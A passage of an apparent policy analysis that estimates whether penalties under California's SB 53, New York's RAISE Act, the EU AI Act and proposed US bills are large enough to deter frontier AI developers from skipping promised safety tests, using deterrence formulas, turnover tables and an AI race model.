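The Court of Appeal accepted this method but removed about $42 million in penalties for conversations in which company representatives had promoted the mesh, because the state hadn't proved what they said. The remaining total covers 241,630 violations.

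The company also argued that the penalty was unconstitutionally excessive, but the court disagreed. In judging such claims, California courts consider how blameworthy the defendant was, how the penalty relates to the harm, what penalties similar laws impose, and whether the defendant can pay.

Courts can also count violations by time. In *People v. Overstock.com* (2017), the Court of Appeal upheld about $6.8 million in penalties against an online retailer for misleading price comparisons. The trial court had counted violations by day rather than by the number of customers who saw the prices. The case is a closer parallel to a false claim about AI testing that stays on a developer's website for months.

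### Counting violations in a single document

A prosecutor would find it harder to count many separate violations under SB 53 than in the case of Johnson & Johnson, which sent out thousands of packages and brochures, each of which could mislead someone. A developer that fails to publish a transparency report has left out one document, however many people use the model.

The penalty clause applies when a developer fails to publish or transmit a "compliant document". A developer whose report omitted all four required summaries could therefore argue that it had published one defective document and committed one violation.

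A breach of a framework is easier to count as several violations. If a developer promises separate tests for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and skips all three, a court could reasonably find three violations, plus a fourth if the transparency report falsely claimed that the tests had taken place. For four violations at $1 million each, with p at 0.2, the developer would expect to pay $800,000, which would deter only the breach with the smallest gain in the table. Repeating the breach on ten releases would produce ten times as many violations, but also ten times the gain.

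False statements are the closest parallel to *Johnson & Johnson* because a court could count violations by the number of people who received them. But the maximum penalty per violation under SB 53 is 400 times the maximum under the Unfair Competition Law. At $1 million each, 241,630 violations would cost about $242 billion. The California Legislature probably did not expect courts to count every reader of a web page at that rate, and a developer would have a strong argument that the total was excessive.

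The bill's history also supports counting fewer violations. The penalty clause sets its limit per violation, but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, comparing SB 53 with the RAISE Act, wrote that liability was "capped to a maximum of one million dollars". A developer's lawyers could quote this to a judge. They could also point out that the penalty depends on the severity of the violation, so a judge could treat a long breach as one severe violation and impose the full $1 million, rather than count each day as a new violation.

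The Attorney General may have a better chance of multiplying penalties under the Unfair Competition Law, because its smaller penalty per violation is better suited to large numbers of violations. Suppose a developer falsely tells a million Californian subscribers that outside experts have tested its model. A penalty of $100 per subscriber would total $100 million, more than the largest gain in the table. The state would have to prove that the statement reached the people it wanted to count, and part of its case against Johnson & Johnson failed on this point. It would also need a misleading statement or some other unlawful practice connected to the subscribers. Penalties would be difficult to multiply if the developer had only failed to send state officials an internal risk summary that no one else was due to receive.

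Lawmakers could settle the question by specifying in the statute how to count violations. The second RAISE Act would count each day, so a repeat violation lasting 30 days could cost $90 million, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. Under New York's current law, the same breach would cost at most $3 million if a court counted it as one violation. The new bill suggests that its sponsors doubt courts would count days unless told to, but a judge interpreting the existing Act need not give any weight to a bill that hasn't passed.

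Counting each day as a separate violation would change the estimate considerably. If a developer ran a test only 180 days after release, a penalty of $1 million a day would reach $180 million. With p at 0.2, the expected sanction would be $36 million. That would exceed the gain from skipping the test if waiting meant losing only a quarter of the developer's two weeks of sales, but not if it meant losing all of them.

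## The view that penalties should grow with the company or with time

A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million, and 0.001% for one that takes in $100 billion. Some lawmakers want to keep penalties from shrinking relative to revenue as companies grow. The European Union ties its maximum fine to a company's worldwide turnover. In 2024 California's legislature tried to tie penalties to the cost of training a model, and several newer American bills would impose a penalty for each day a breach lasts.

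### Why a share of turnover keeps its weight

A developer that skips a test to release a model early gains mainly from extra sales, so its gain tends to rise with its revenue. Suppose that waiting would have lost those sales for good, and ignore the cost of the test itself. As a share of annual revenue, R, the gain is

b ÷ R = (d ÷ 365) × s × m,

where d, s and m are again the days saved, the new model's share of revenue and the profit margin on that share. A penalty equal to a fraction f of annual revenue deters the breach if

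p × f ≥ (d ÷ 365) × s × m.

The company's revenue cancels out of the calculation, so the same percentage works as well against a company with $100 billion in revenue as against one with $1 billion, if both depend equally on the new model and have the same profit margin. The table below assumes that the company releases the model two weeks early and has a profit margin of 50%.

| Share of revenue that depends on the new model | Gain as a share of annual revenue | Chance of punishment needed with a 3% penalty | Chance needed with a 1% penalty |
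|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.10% | 3% | 10% |
| 20% | 0.38% | 13% | 38% |
| 50% | 0.96% | 32% | 96% |
| 100% | 1.92% | 64% | Cannot deter |

A company with many other products is near the top of the table, and a 3% penalty would deter it even if the authorities punished only one breach in thirty. A laboratory that earns most of its money from its newest model is near the bottom. If p is 0.2, a 3% penalty deters the laboratory only if the new model brings in less than about 31% of its revenue.

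The argument for scaling penalties with company size is weaker if the penalty is supposed to reflect harm, as in Polinsky and Shavell's formula. A small laboratory could release a model as dangerous as a large company's, and its low turnover would be a poor reason to fine it less.

### How the Commission can fine a provider

The EU caps fines at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the cap grows with a company's turnover only above €500 million. For a provider with €50 million in turnover, the €15 million cap is 30% of a year's sales.

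The AI Act also has a better-known ceiling of 7% of turnover or €35 million. It applies to prohibited uses of AI, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #11* explains, not to a provider that fails to test a general-purpose model.

Article 101 lets the Commission fine only intentional or negligent failures. A provider acted intentionally if it knew the Act required a test and released the model without running it. It was probably negligent if it forgot to assign the test to anybody. But it would have a good defence if it ran what it reasonably believed to be state-of-the-art tests and later learned of better ones.

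The European Commission can also fine a provider that refuses it access to a model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission request access to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and set a deadline. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would show what the evaluators did.

Article 101, as published by the European Commission, sets the same 3% ceiling for refusing access or ignoring a request for information as for breaking the Act's main rules. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in September 2026, so a provider that gave a misleading answer could face that ceiling. The limit for misleading the authorities about other kinds of AI system is 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, according to Freshfields.

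The high maximum fine for misleading answers makes hiding a skipped test riskier than admitting it. That maximum is a weaker deterrent if the skipped test alone would bring a fine close to 3%, because Article 101 doesn't specify whether the fines for two infringements can together exceed 3%.

When it sets a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, whether the fine is proportionate and appropriate, and any commitments the provider has made to the Commission or under a code of practice. The article doesn't mention the provider's gain from the breach. Freshfields points out that fines are harder to predict because these criteria are less detailed than those for other AI systems, which include the company's finances, cooperation and previous infringements.

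The European Commission must then send the provider its preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond. The Commission's implementing regulation, adopted on 20 July 2026, gives the provider at least 21 days to submit up to 50 pages of comments, plus annexes. The provider can also see the evidence in the Commission's file, although only named outside lawyers and experts may read most of the confidential parts.

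The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the breach or from the end of a continuing breach. Each step in its investigation, such as a request for information, restarts the five years, up to a total of ten. Time spent in the EU Court of Justice doesn't count.

A provider can work out the maximum fine it faces, but the implementing regulation contains no method for calculating a fine, so it doesn't help the provider estimate the likely amount.

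If the provider appeals, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The risk of an increase gives a provider some reason not to appeal automatically.

For models on the market before August 2025, full enforcement was due to start in August 2027, a year later than for new models, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

### The ceiling for four developers

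The maximum fine for a decision made in 2026 would be based on 2025 turnover and would rise by $30 million for every additional $1 billion. The table below uses round turnover assumptions for 2025, which are much rougher for OpenAI and Anthropic than for Alphabet and Meta.

| Company | Assumed 2025 turnover | EU ceiling at 3% | Number of $1 million penalties that would equal it |
|---|---|---|---|
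| Alphabet | $400 billion | $12 billion | 12,000 |
| Meta | $200 billion | $6 billion | 6,000 |
| OpenAI | $13 billion | $390 million | 390 |
| Anthropic | $5 billion | $150 million | 150 |

Alphabet's maximum penalty is about 30 times OpenAI's, mostly because of its advertising revenue. Suppose two companies each earn $20 billion a year from AI models, and one of them also earns $380 billion from advertising and other products. If both skip the same test, the company with the advertising business faces a penalty of up to $12 billion, and the other faces up to $600 million.

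The gap is less arbitrary if the larger company also uses its models to attract advertising, because then it gains more from an early release than its AI sales suggest. Counting all turnover also prevents a company from lowering its maximum fine by recording AI revenue under another product. And if the maximum is too high, the Commission can impose a smaller fine, but it can't exceed a maximum that is too low.

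The ceiling is more likely to be too low for a fast-growing laboratory. Suppose a laboratory's revenue grows from $10 billion in 2025 to $30 billion in 2026. A fine decided in late 2026 could not exceed $300 million, which is 1% of its 2026 revenue. If half of that revenue depends on a new model and half of the model's revenue is profit, releasing the model two weeks early is worth about $288 million. Even the maximum fine would deter the laboratory only if punishment were almost certain.

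A slower case could lead to a larger fine. Article 101 doesn't define "the preceding financial year", but the natural reading is the year before the Commission's decision. If the Commission decided the same case in 2027, the ceiling would rise to $900 million, and a 32% chance of punishment would be enough to deter the company. Delay would lower the ceiling for a company with falling sales.

It is also unclear whose turnover counts. Freshfields describes the base as "group turnover", but Article 101 does not contain the word "group". The difference could be large for xAI because its owner, SpaceX, has other businesses.

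### Using the cost of training

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have capped penalties at 10% of the cost of training the model, or 30% for a repeat violation, so advertising revenue would not have counted. Because the limit would have depended on training cost rather than on a previous year's sales, a developer would have known the approximate amount before releasing the model.

SB 1047's formula, 10% of the training cost, gives more than 3% of turnover only if the training cost exceeds 30% of turnover. That threshold is $3.9 billion for a laboratory with $13 billion in turnover, and $120 billion for a company with $400 billion. The formula would therefore have been relatively severe for laboratories that spend heavily before their sales catch up, and mild for large companies with other sources of income.

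Training cost is a poor guide to danger, however. If a developer learns to train an equally capable model for a tenth of the cost, its maximum penalty falls by nine-tenths, while the harm the model could do and the profit from releasing it early stay the same. The cost may also be hard to prove. According to the California State Assembly, the Attorney General would have enforced the bill. The Attorney General would have needed the developer's records to calculate the cost of the computing power, especially if the developer owned its data centres.

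Newer bills use AI spending to decide which companies to cover, but not to set their penalties. The proposed second RAISE Act in New York would cover any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, according to PYMNTS. Its penalties would still be fixed sums per day.

### Charging by the day

Once a company has paid a fixed penalty, it has no financial reason to end the breach unless it expects a second case, whereas a daily penalty keeps growing until the company complies. Article 101 counts the duration of a breach as one factor in setting a single fine. It also mentions a "periodic penalty payment" but sets no rate and contains no separate power to impose one.

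Several bills in Congress would charge by the day:

- **The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025.** Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed fines of at least $1 million a day for developers that refuse to take part in a federal testing programme or release an advanced model without complying, according to PolicyRisk. The Department of Energy would run the tests. In a copy from June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 2938* gave the bill's referral to a Senate committee in September 2025 as its latest action.
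- **The FRONTIER Act.** Representative Jay Obernolte introduced this bill in July 2026, after releasing an earlier draft with Representative Lori Trahan. It would allow up to $1 million per violation and count each day separately, as Lori Trahan's office's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows.
- **The Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026.** Senators Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim introduced this bill, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. Mills dates it to 24 September 2026 and reports penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, though that figure needs checking against the bill itself. As of early October, the Senate had not scheduled a committee vote.
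- **A bill on access for the National Security Agency.** A developer that refused the agency access to test its model could owe at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. It would first get seven days to comply.

The table below shows what one violation would cost over a full year under each bill and under the second RAISE Act. The last column gives the turnover at which the EU's 3% ceiling would equal that amount.

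| Proposal | Daily penalty | Cost of one year | Turnover with the same EU ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency access bill | At least $100,000 | At least $36.5 million | $1.2 billion |
| Warner, Schatz and Kim | Up to $250,000 | Up to $91.25 million | $3 billion |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | At least $1 million | At least $365 million | $12.2 billion |
| FRONTIER Act, main duties | Up to $1 million | Up to $365 million | $12.2 billion |
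| Second RAISE Act, first violation | Up to $1 million | Up to $365 million | $12.2 billion |
| Second RAISE Act, later violations | Up to $3 million | Up to $1.1 billion | $36.5 billion |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | Up to $10 million | Up to $3.65 billion | $122 billion |

The FRONTIER Act sets the highest rate, for breaking an emergency order that suspends or restricts a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A first, provisional order lasts up to 45 days, so ignoring it throughout could cost $450 million. A developer would reach the full-year figure only if the government kept renewing its orders.

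The FRONTIER Act is also the bill most likely to affect the state caps directly. It would bar states from imposing their own duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. Developers would then face up to $1 million a day under federal law instead of $1 million or $3 million per violation under state law. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), the bill was still in a House committee in September 2026, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

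A daily penalty works best against an omission that is cheap to correct. Suppose a developer has failed to file a report that would cost $20,000 to prepare. Once the authorities find the omission, even $100,000 a day gives the developer a strong reason to file immediately. A daily penalty also partly makes up for slow detection, because a breach found after 300 days costs the developer ten times as much as one found after 30.

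A daily penalty works less well when the company gains most of the benefit at the start. If a developer releases a model two weeks early and finishes the missing test in that time, it might owe only $14 million at $1 million a day. Under the earlier estimate, those two weeks would be worth $72 million to a developer with $70 billion in annual revenue, if waiting would have lost the sales for good. A court could decide that the breach continued for as long as the model remained on sale, but only if the law treated releasing the model without the test as the violation.

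Fixed daily penalties also matter less to a company as it grows. The $1 million a day in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill probably would not hurt the largest companies if courts impose only that minimum, although Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes it as high enough to do so. A developer with $70 billion in annual revenue that gets 5% of it from a banned model, and keeps half of that as profit, earns about $4.8 million a day from the model, so it could pay the penalty and keep about $3.8 million a day. On the same assumptions, the penalty would cancel the profit only for developers with annual revenue below about $14.6 billion.

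A penalty of $1 million a day could ruin a small developer. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill makes that amount the minimum, so a judge could not reduce it for a small company that released an open-source model. The FRONTIER Act makes it the maximum, so a judge could impose less. But unlike the state laws, the act would apply its penalties to every frontier developer, including small ones.

Under the FRONTIER Act, larger companies have more duties but face the same maximum daily penalty for each violation. The highest tier covers developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, counted over three years. They must hire a licensed organisation to assess how well they control catastrophic risk and to report at least every six months.

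Lawmakers could make penalties grow with both company size and time by charging a share of average daily turnover for each day of a breach. In the example of the banned model, the developer's daily profit is 2.5% of its daily turnover. Once the authorities had found the breach, a daily charge above 2.5% would remove that profit, whatever the company's size.

### Why fines may stay below the ceiling

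The 3% figure is a limit, and actual fines can be much smaller. Ireland's privacy regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023, roughly 1% of Meta's turnover in the previous year, although EU privacy law allows up to 4%.

Article 101 requires fines to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", and those aims can conflict. Suppose a company with $400 billion in turnover gains $384 million by releasing a model two weeks early, and the chance of punishment is 20%. To deter it, the fine has to be about $1.9 billion, which is only a sixth of the ceiling but five times the gain. The company's lawyers could argue that the extra $1.5 billion punishes it for breaches nobody proved. The Commission could reply that a fine equal to the gain would not be dissuasive, because most breaches go unpunished.

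For a specialist laboratory, the maximum fine may be too low to deter. A laboratory with $13 billion in turnover, all of it dependent on the new model, would gain about $249 million from the same two weeks. With the same 20% chance of punishment, the fine would have to be about $1.25 billion to offset that gain, more than three times the $390 million that Article 101 allows.

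## The view that low penalties suit duties to disclose

Defenders of SB 53 as written see it mainly as a way for the public and the state to find out about dangerous models. On this view, a penalty for a missing report only has to be large enough to make the developer publish it. Scott Wiener, the bill's author, told the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that it would show "that safety does not stifle success". He ended one social media message about the bill with "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 would not make developers liable for the harm their models cause.

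SB 53 draws on the work of experts whom Governor Newsom appointed after vetoing SB 1047. Their June 2025 report described how tobacco companies had concealed what they knew about smoking and cancer, and it recommended that AI developers disclose risks early. The report favoured a "trust, but verify" approach but endorsed no particular bill, according to the California State Senate. It also contained no serious discussion of legal liability, according to *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, published by Transformer. The report therefore supports a duty to disclose but offers little guidance on how large the penalty should be.

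Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and had an interest in doing so. It said the law would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed, so the duties would cost it little, and they would also bind its competitors. According to Project Liberty's *The AI safety law that Big Tech supported*, Wiener had also asked Google, Meta and OpenAI for their views, and most executives stayed neutral. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency, which could have spared it separate Californian duties.

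Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser and a prominent critic of SB 1047, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *Turning a Blind Eye* that SB 53 was not very harmful and in many ways good. He was much harsher about a California pricing law with penalties of up to $6 million per violation and possible prison terms. He thinks that law is worded so broadly that officials will never enforce it evenly. Ball did not apply this argument to SB 53's penalties, but it is a reason to keep penalties modest when a duty is loosely worded.

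### Choosing between a specific promise and a vague one

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer decides how precise to make the promises in its framework. It can promise that outside biologists will test every new model before release, or it can promise "appropriate" testing. A court could easily tell whether the biologists had tested the model, but it would have much more trouble deciding whether the testing was appropriate.

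Suppose the specific promise is worth V to the developer for each release, because customers and officials trust it more. In a share q of releases, the test would cause a delay costing c. The developer then either waits and loses c, or breaks its promise and expects to pay pF. If a vague promise costs nothing, the developer makes the specific one when

V > q × min(c, pF).

In the table below, the specific promise is worth $500,000 per release, one release in ten would face a $20 million delay, and the chance of punishment is 20%.

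| Penalty (F) | Average cost of the specific promise per release | What the developer promises | What it does when the test would cause a delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $20,000 | The specific test | Skips it and breaks the promise |
| $10 million | $200,000 | The specific test | Skips it and breaks the promise |
| $50 million | $1 million | "Appropriate" testing | Skips it without a clear breach |
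| $100 million | $2 million | "Appropriate" testing | Skips it without a clear breach |

The developer switches to the vague promise once the penalty passes $25 million, but it waits for the test only if the penalty reaches $100 million. Raising the penalty therefore never produces a specific promise that the developer always keeps. With a $1 million penalty, the public at least knows which test to ask about, and the Attorney General has a clear breach to pursue.

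The result changes if the specific promise is worth more than $2 million per release, perhaps because large customers insist on it. The developer then makes the promise whatever the penalty, and keeps it if the penalty is at least $100 million. The argument for low penalties is strongest when nobody outside the company puts much value on precise commitments.

It also leaves out the developer's right to amend its framework. If withdrawing the promise publicly would cost the developer $1 million in embarrassment, the specific promise costs it at most $100,000 per release on average, so the developer keeps making the promise however large the penalty. Once the penalty exceeds $5 million, the developer also prefers an open amendment to a secret breach, which is a better result for a law about disclosure. But SB 53 gives the developer 30 days to publish an amendment, so on a plain reading it could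 change the framework, release the model and tell the public weeks later.

Lawmakers could remove the vague option by requiring every framework to specify its tests, when they will take place and who will run them. In the example, a $100 million penalty would then make the developer wait for the test. However, Anthropic's letter to the Assembly committee opposed the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, and a test written into a statute could become outdated quickly. A legal minimum can also weaken existing practice. In 2026 Microsoft changed its framework reviews from every six months to at least every twelve months, and attributed the new schedule to regulatory obligations.

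Outside audits, such as those Illinois will require from 2028, would make breaches easier to find. Audits alone would not make promises clearer, because an auditor can't check much against the word "appropriate". If audits raised the chance of punishment from 20% to 90%, the developer in the example would switch to the vague promise at a penalty of about $5.6 million instead of $25 million. Audits would work better alongside minimum content rules, or if the published summaries showed customers which promises the auditor couldn't check.

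### Frameworks before and after SB 53

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced what happened to each commitment in twelve revisions of seven developers' safety frameworks. In revisions published before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, 78% of the materially changed commitments were weakened, removed or moved to another document. In later revisions, the figure was 72%. Both percentages exclude new commitments.

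Zhu also found that, among the eight revisions for which developers published any account, those accounts failed to clearly identify 60% of material changes before SB 53 took effect and 67% afterwards. These figures include changes for which the account gave only the general subject. Zhu makes no causal claim from so few revisions. Language models did much of the coding, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently.

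The January cutoff is also awkward, since xAI published a new framework on 30 December 2025, probably with SB 53 in mind. Moving that revision into the later group barely changes the result. A bigger problem is that a commitment can become weaker without becoming vaguer. For example, Meta replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for its high-risk category, and disclosed the change. The new rule is more permissive but still fairly specific.

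Some commitments became vaguer after SB 53 took effect. The December version of xAI's framework required a model to be dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. The June 2026 version replaced that limit with a general test of whether risks were acceptable, and Zhu found no published explanation for the change. But Google DeepMind made a similar change in September 2025, a week before Newsom signed SB 53, when it stopped giving a doubling in the pace of AI progress as an example of a dangerous acceleration. Developers evidently have reasons to be vague that don't depend on penalties under SB 53.

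Anthropic now keeps a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other regulations, separate from its older Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary and describes what the company considers best practice. Breaking a promise in the voluntary policy would not clearly expose Anthropic to a penalty, although a false statement about its safety practices could still break the law.

One of Anthropic's security commitments became less detailed when it moved from the voluntary policy to the compliance framework. The voluntary policy said the company expected its audits to include independent validation of risk assessments and testing by renowned experts. As Zhu records, the compliance framework says more generally that Anthropic regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed.

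Supporters of low penalties would predict this pattern, but it involves only one commitment, and Anthropic was rewriting the whole voluntary policy at the time. The company said the rewrite was a move to commitments it could realistically meet alone. If fear of penalties did play a part, California's $1 million cap was not low enough to prevent it. The company's lawyers may also have been thinking of the EU, where fines are far larger.

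### Honest mistakes and missing reports

A developer that expects a heavy penalty for a wrong statement has a reason to say less. SB 53 encourages developers to disclose more than it requires, but each extra statement could turn out to be false. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 2% chance that a court will penalise it over an optional test result. With a $1 million penalty, publishing the result costs it $20,000 on average. With a $100 million penalty, the average cost is $2 million, and the developer would probably leave the result out.

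SB 53 addresses this problem by exempting reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that honestly reports a low risk after competent testing should owe nothing if the model later proves dangerous, but a developer whose staff had warned that the test was broken would owe a penalty. The law also lets developers amend an incident report as they learn more, and it keeps those reports out of public records requests.

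These protections weaken the case for a low cap, because a developer that makes an honest and reasonable mistake is exempt from penalties however high the cap is. Some risk remains, since a court decides later whether the mistake was reasonable. Lawmakers who raised penalties for deliberate falsehoods could widen the exemption at the same time.

The exemption covers only false or misleading statements. It doesn't excuse a developer that fails to publish a document, report an incident or follow its framework. A developer could honestly believe its transparency report was complete and still face a penalty for omitting a required summary. Trade associations complained about penalties for paperwork errors and wanted the state to concentrate on material failures, and they have a better argument here.

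A failure to report differs from an inaccurate report because it leaves the state with nothing to correct. Higher penalties for failing to report should lead developers to report more, although some reports would concern trivial events, while higher penalties for inaccuracy could lead them to report less. SB 53 caps the penalty for both at $1 million, but the argument about candour supports a low cap only for inaccuracy. A statute could instead set a high penalty for hiding an incident and a low one for an incomplete first report.

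### Complying without a large fine

Supporters of modest penalties also argue that large companies often obey a clear legal duty even if the fine is small. The California working group noted that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without violating any existing law. Under SB 53, an in-house lawyer can now tell a product manager that skipping a test violates state law, not just company policy, and directors may take that seriously whatever the penalty.

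The law firm ZwillGen likewise told developers to ensure "rigorous compliance" with their frameworks because misleading statements could now bring civil liability. SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to let employees report dangers or violations anonymously, and to update those employees each month on any investigation. That makes it harder for a manager to ignore a concern. In Wharton's *SB 53*, Jon Iwry suggests that investors, customers and supply contracts could put pressure even on companies too small for the law to cover.

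Anthropic and xAI published their frameworks early, which fits this account, but publishing a document takes little work. Most of the largest developers already had a safety framework, so their compliance with these duties is weak evidence of what they would do if a promised test delayed a valuable release.

There is little direct evidence on whether developers follow their frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found few outside assessments of this, and cited a study in which companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. Companies might follow a legal duty more reliably than a voluntary one, but that record is a reason not to assume that they will comply.

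Stanford Law School argues that disclosure works only alongside enforcement and performance standards, noting that financial disclosure did not prevent the 2008 crash and nutrition labels have not ended obesity. In both cases, disclosure left a large problem unsolved but may still have affected the companies that had to disclose.

### A modest law as a first step

Supporters can also argue that a modest law is better than a strict bill that fails. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state proposals had stalled by June 2026, while those that resembled industry practice had become law. AI companies resisted even SB 53, a mild bill, because they saw it as a first step toward more regulation, according to Albergotti (2025) in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*.

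From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services and Attorney General must report each year on critical safety incidents and whistleblower complaints. The Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions of the models and companies covered, but it has no duty to review the penalties. Lawmakers could use these reports and recommendations to strengthen the law, but the reports will be anonymised and combined, so lawmakers may not be able to tell which developers keep having problems.

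Published frameworks may also help victims because, as Transformer notes, judges and juries could use them to decide what counts as reasonable care in a later lawsuit. Damages could then far exceed $1 million, but that risk gives developers another reason to avoid specific promises.

Illinois added independent audits less than a year after SB 53 became law, which supports the idea that a modest law can lead to a stronger one. New York is a counterexample on penalties, because California's low cap helped New York's governor negotiate lower maximums there. Wharton suggests that California's lawmakers may have set a low cap because they wanted to prevent disasters rather than punish companies afterwards, or because they made concessions to get a bill passed. If the second explanation is right, the cap reflects what was politically possible in 2025 and is a poor guide to what would deter a developer.

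### Evidence that could decide the question

If New York or Congress raises penalties, researchers could compare how many promises in each framework name a test, a numerical limit, a deadline or an outside tester before and after the change. A fall in that number would support the argument that higher penalties lead developers to make vaguer promises, especially if developers not covered by the law did not make similar cuts. Researchers would also have to count promises that developers moved into voluntary documents, as Anthropic's case shows.

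The argument about compliance needs evidence from releases in which a promised test would have caused an expensive delay. Illinois auditors will see unredacted documents and could record whether the developer waited, amended its framework or went ahead in breach of it. A low cap may be enough if developers usually wait even when the penalty is small compared with the cost of waiting. If they usually go ahead, their record of filing reports on time is poor evidence of how they behave when compliance is expensive.

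## The view that no fine restrains a company in a race

Under the assumptions used earlier, the EU could fine Alphabet up to about $12 billion. Even that might not deter a company that believed it was about to win or lose most of the market for advanced AI. One reason is that a company in a close race may gain more from skipping a test than any fine could take away. Another is that an AI catastrophe could cost more than the developer owns, so the developer would ignore part of the harm it risked.

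### What a company gains by getting ahead

The earlier estimate was that a developer with $70 billion in revenue could gain $72 million by releasing a model two weeks early. It included only sales and testing costs, not the chance that those two weeks would decide who leads the market.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its project then succeeds with probability s or causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Taking more precautions therefore slows a team down but makes a disaster less likely if it wins.

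A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other. Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But it would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

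s = μ ÷ (e × n),

up to a maximum of 1. With two teams, and with μ and e both equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If two teams mind losing only half as much, they both take every precaution.

The model contains no penalty, but adding one is simple. Suppose that, whether or not it wins, a team expects to pay t for taking no precautions and proportionately less for taking some. If t is a share of the value of success, the balance becomes s = μ × (1/n + t) ÷ e. With two teams and a success worth $100 billion, an expected penalty of $10 billion raises the safety level from 0.5 to 0.6, while one of $1 million raises it to 0.50001.

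The next table shows the same incentives for two companies that each decide whether to run one required test. Its figures are illustrative and don't come from Armstrong and colleagues. Winning the market is worth $100 billion, and the companies have equal chances of winning if they make the same choice. If only one company skips the test, it has a 70% chance of winning. A winner that skipped the test has a 10% chance of a disaster that wipes out its profit.

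| Expected profit | B runs the test | B skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| **A runs the test** | A $50 billion, B $50 billion | A $30 billion, B $63 billion |
| **A skips the test** | A $63 billion, B $30 billion | A $45 billion, B $45 billion |

Company A gains $13 billion by skipping the test if Company B runs it, and $15 billion if B also skips it. B faces the same choice, so both skip the test and expect $45 billion each, although each would expect $50 billion if both ran it.

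If the expected sanction (the fine multiplied by the chance of punishment) is below $13 billion, it doesn't change either company's behavior. Between $13 billion and $15 billion, each company runs the test only if it expects the other to. Above $15 billion, both run it. If the chance of punishment is 20%, the fine must exceed $75 billion to guarantee that both run the test. Alphabet's maximum fine of $12 billion would be too low even if it were certain to be imposed.

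The effect on A also depends on whether B faces the same penalty. If only A faces an expected sanction of $20 billion, A runs the test and B skips it. A's chance of winning falls to 30%, and its expected profit falls from $45 billion to $30 billion. If B faces the same sanction, both companies run the test and neither pays a penalty. A keeps its 50% chance of winning, and its expected profit is $50 billion. A company might therefore oppose a penalty that only it would face but support the same penalty for everyone. Anthropic had this reason, among others, to support SB 53.

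Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds a similar difference in a model of three companies that choose how fast to develop AI. A company acting alone accepts another month's delay only if that month lowers cumulative hazard, a measure of the total risk of catastrophe, by at least 8.3 percentage points. Under a rule that binds all three, a reduction of 0.25 points is enough. Most of the difference comes from competition for the market. If one company slows down alone, its rivals slow down too, but by less.

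### How much one test changes the odds

In the two-company example, skipping one test raises a company's chance of winning by 20 percentage points. That is a large advantage for skipping a test that might take two weeks. If the advantage were smaller, the penalty needed to deter the company would be much smaller too.

One way to estimate the effect is Gan's model, in which each month of lead multiplies a company's odds against each rival by about 1.08. With three otherwise evenly matched companies, a two-week lead raises a company's chance of winning from 33.3% to about 34.1%. The table below shows what that gain is worth, ignoring any extra risk of disaster.

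| Value of winning the market | Gain from a two-week lead | Penalty needed if p is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $77 million | $390 million |
| $100 billion | $770 million | $3.9 billion |
| $1 trillion | $7.7 billion | $39 billion |

The state caps are far too low to deter a developer in any row unless courts count hundreds of violations. The EU could fine Alphabet or Meta enough to deter them in the second row, while OpenAI's assumed maximum fine of $390 million is barely enough in the first. No company's maximum fine is enough in the third. The claim that no fine can restrain a company in a race is therefore too strong for a large company with other businesses, unless it values the lead at several hundred billion dollars. The claim is more plausible for a specialist laboratory, whose turnover is small compared with what it hopes to win.

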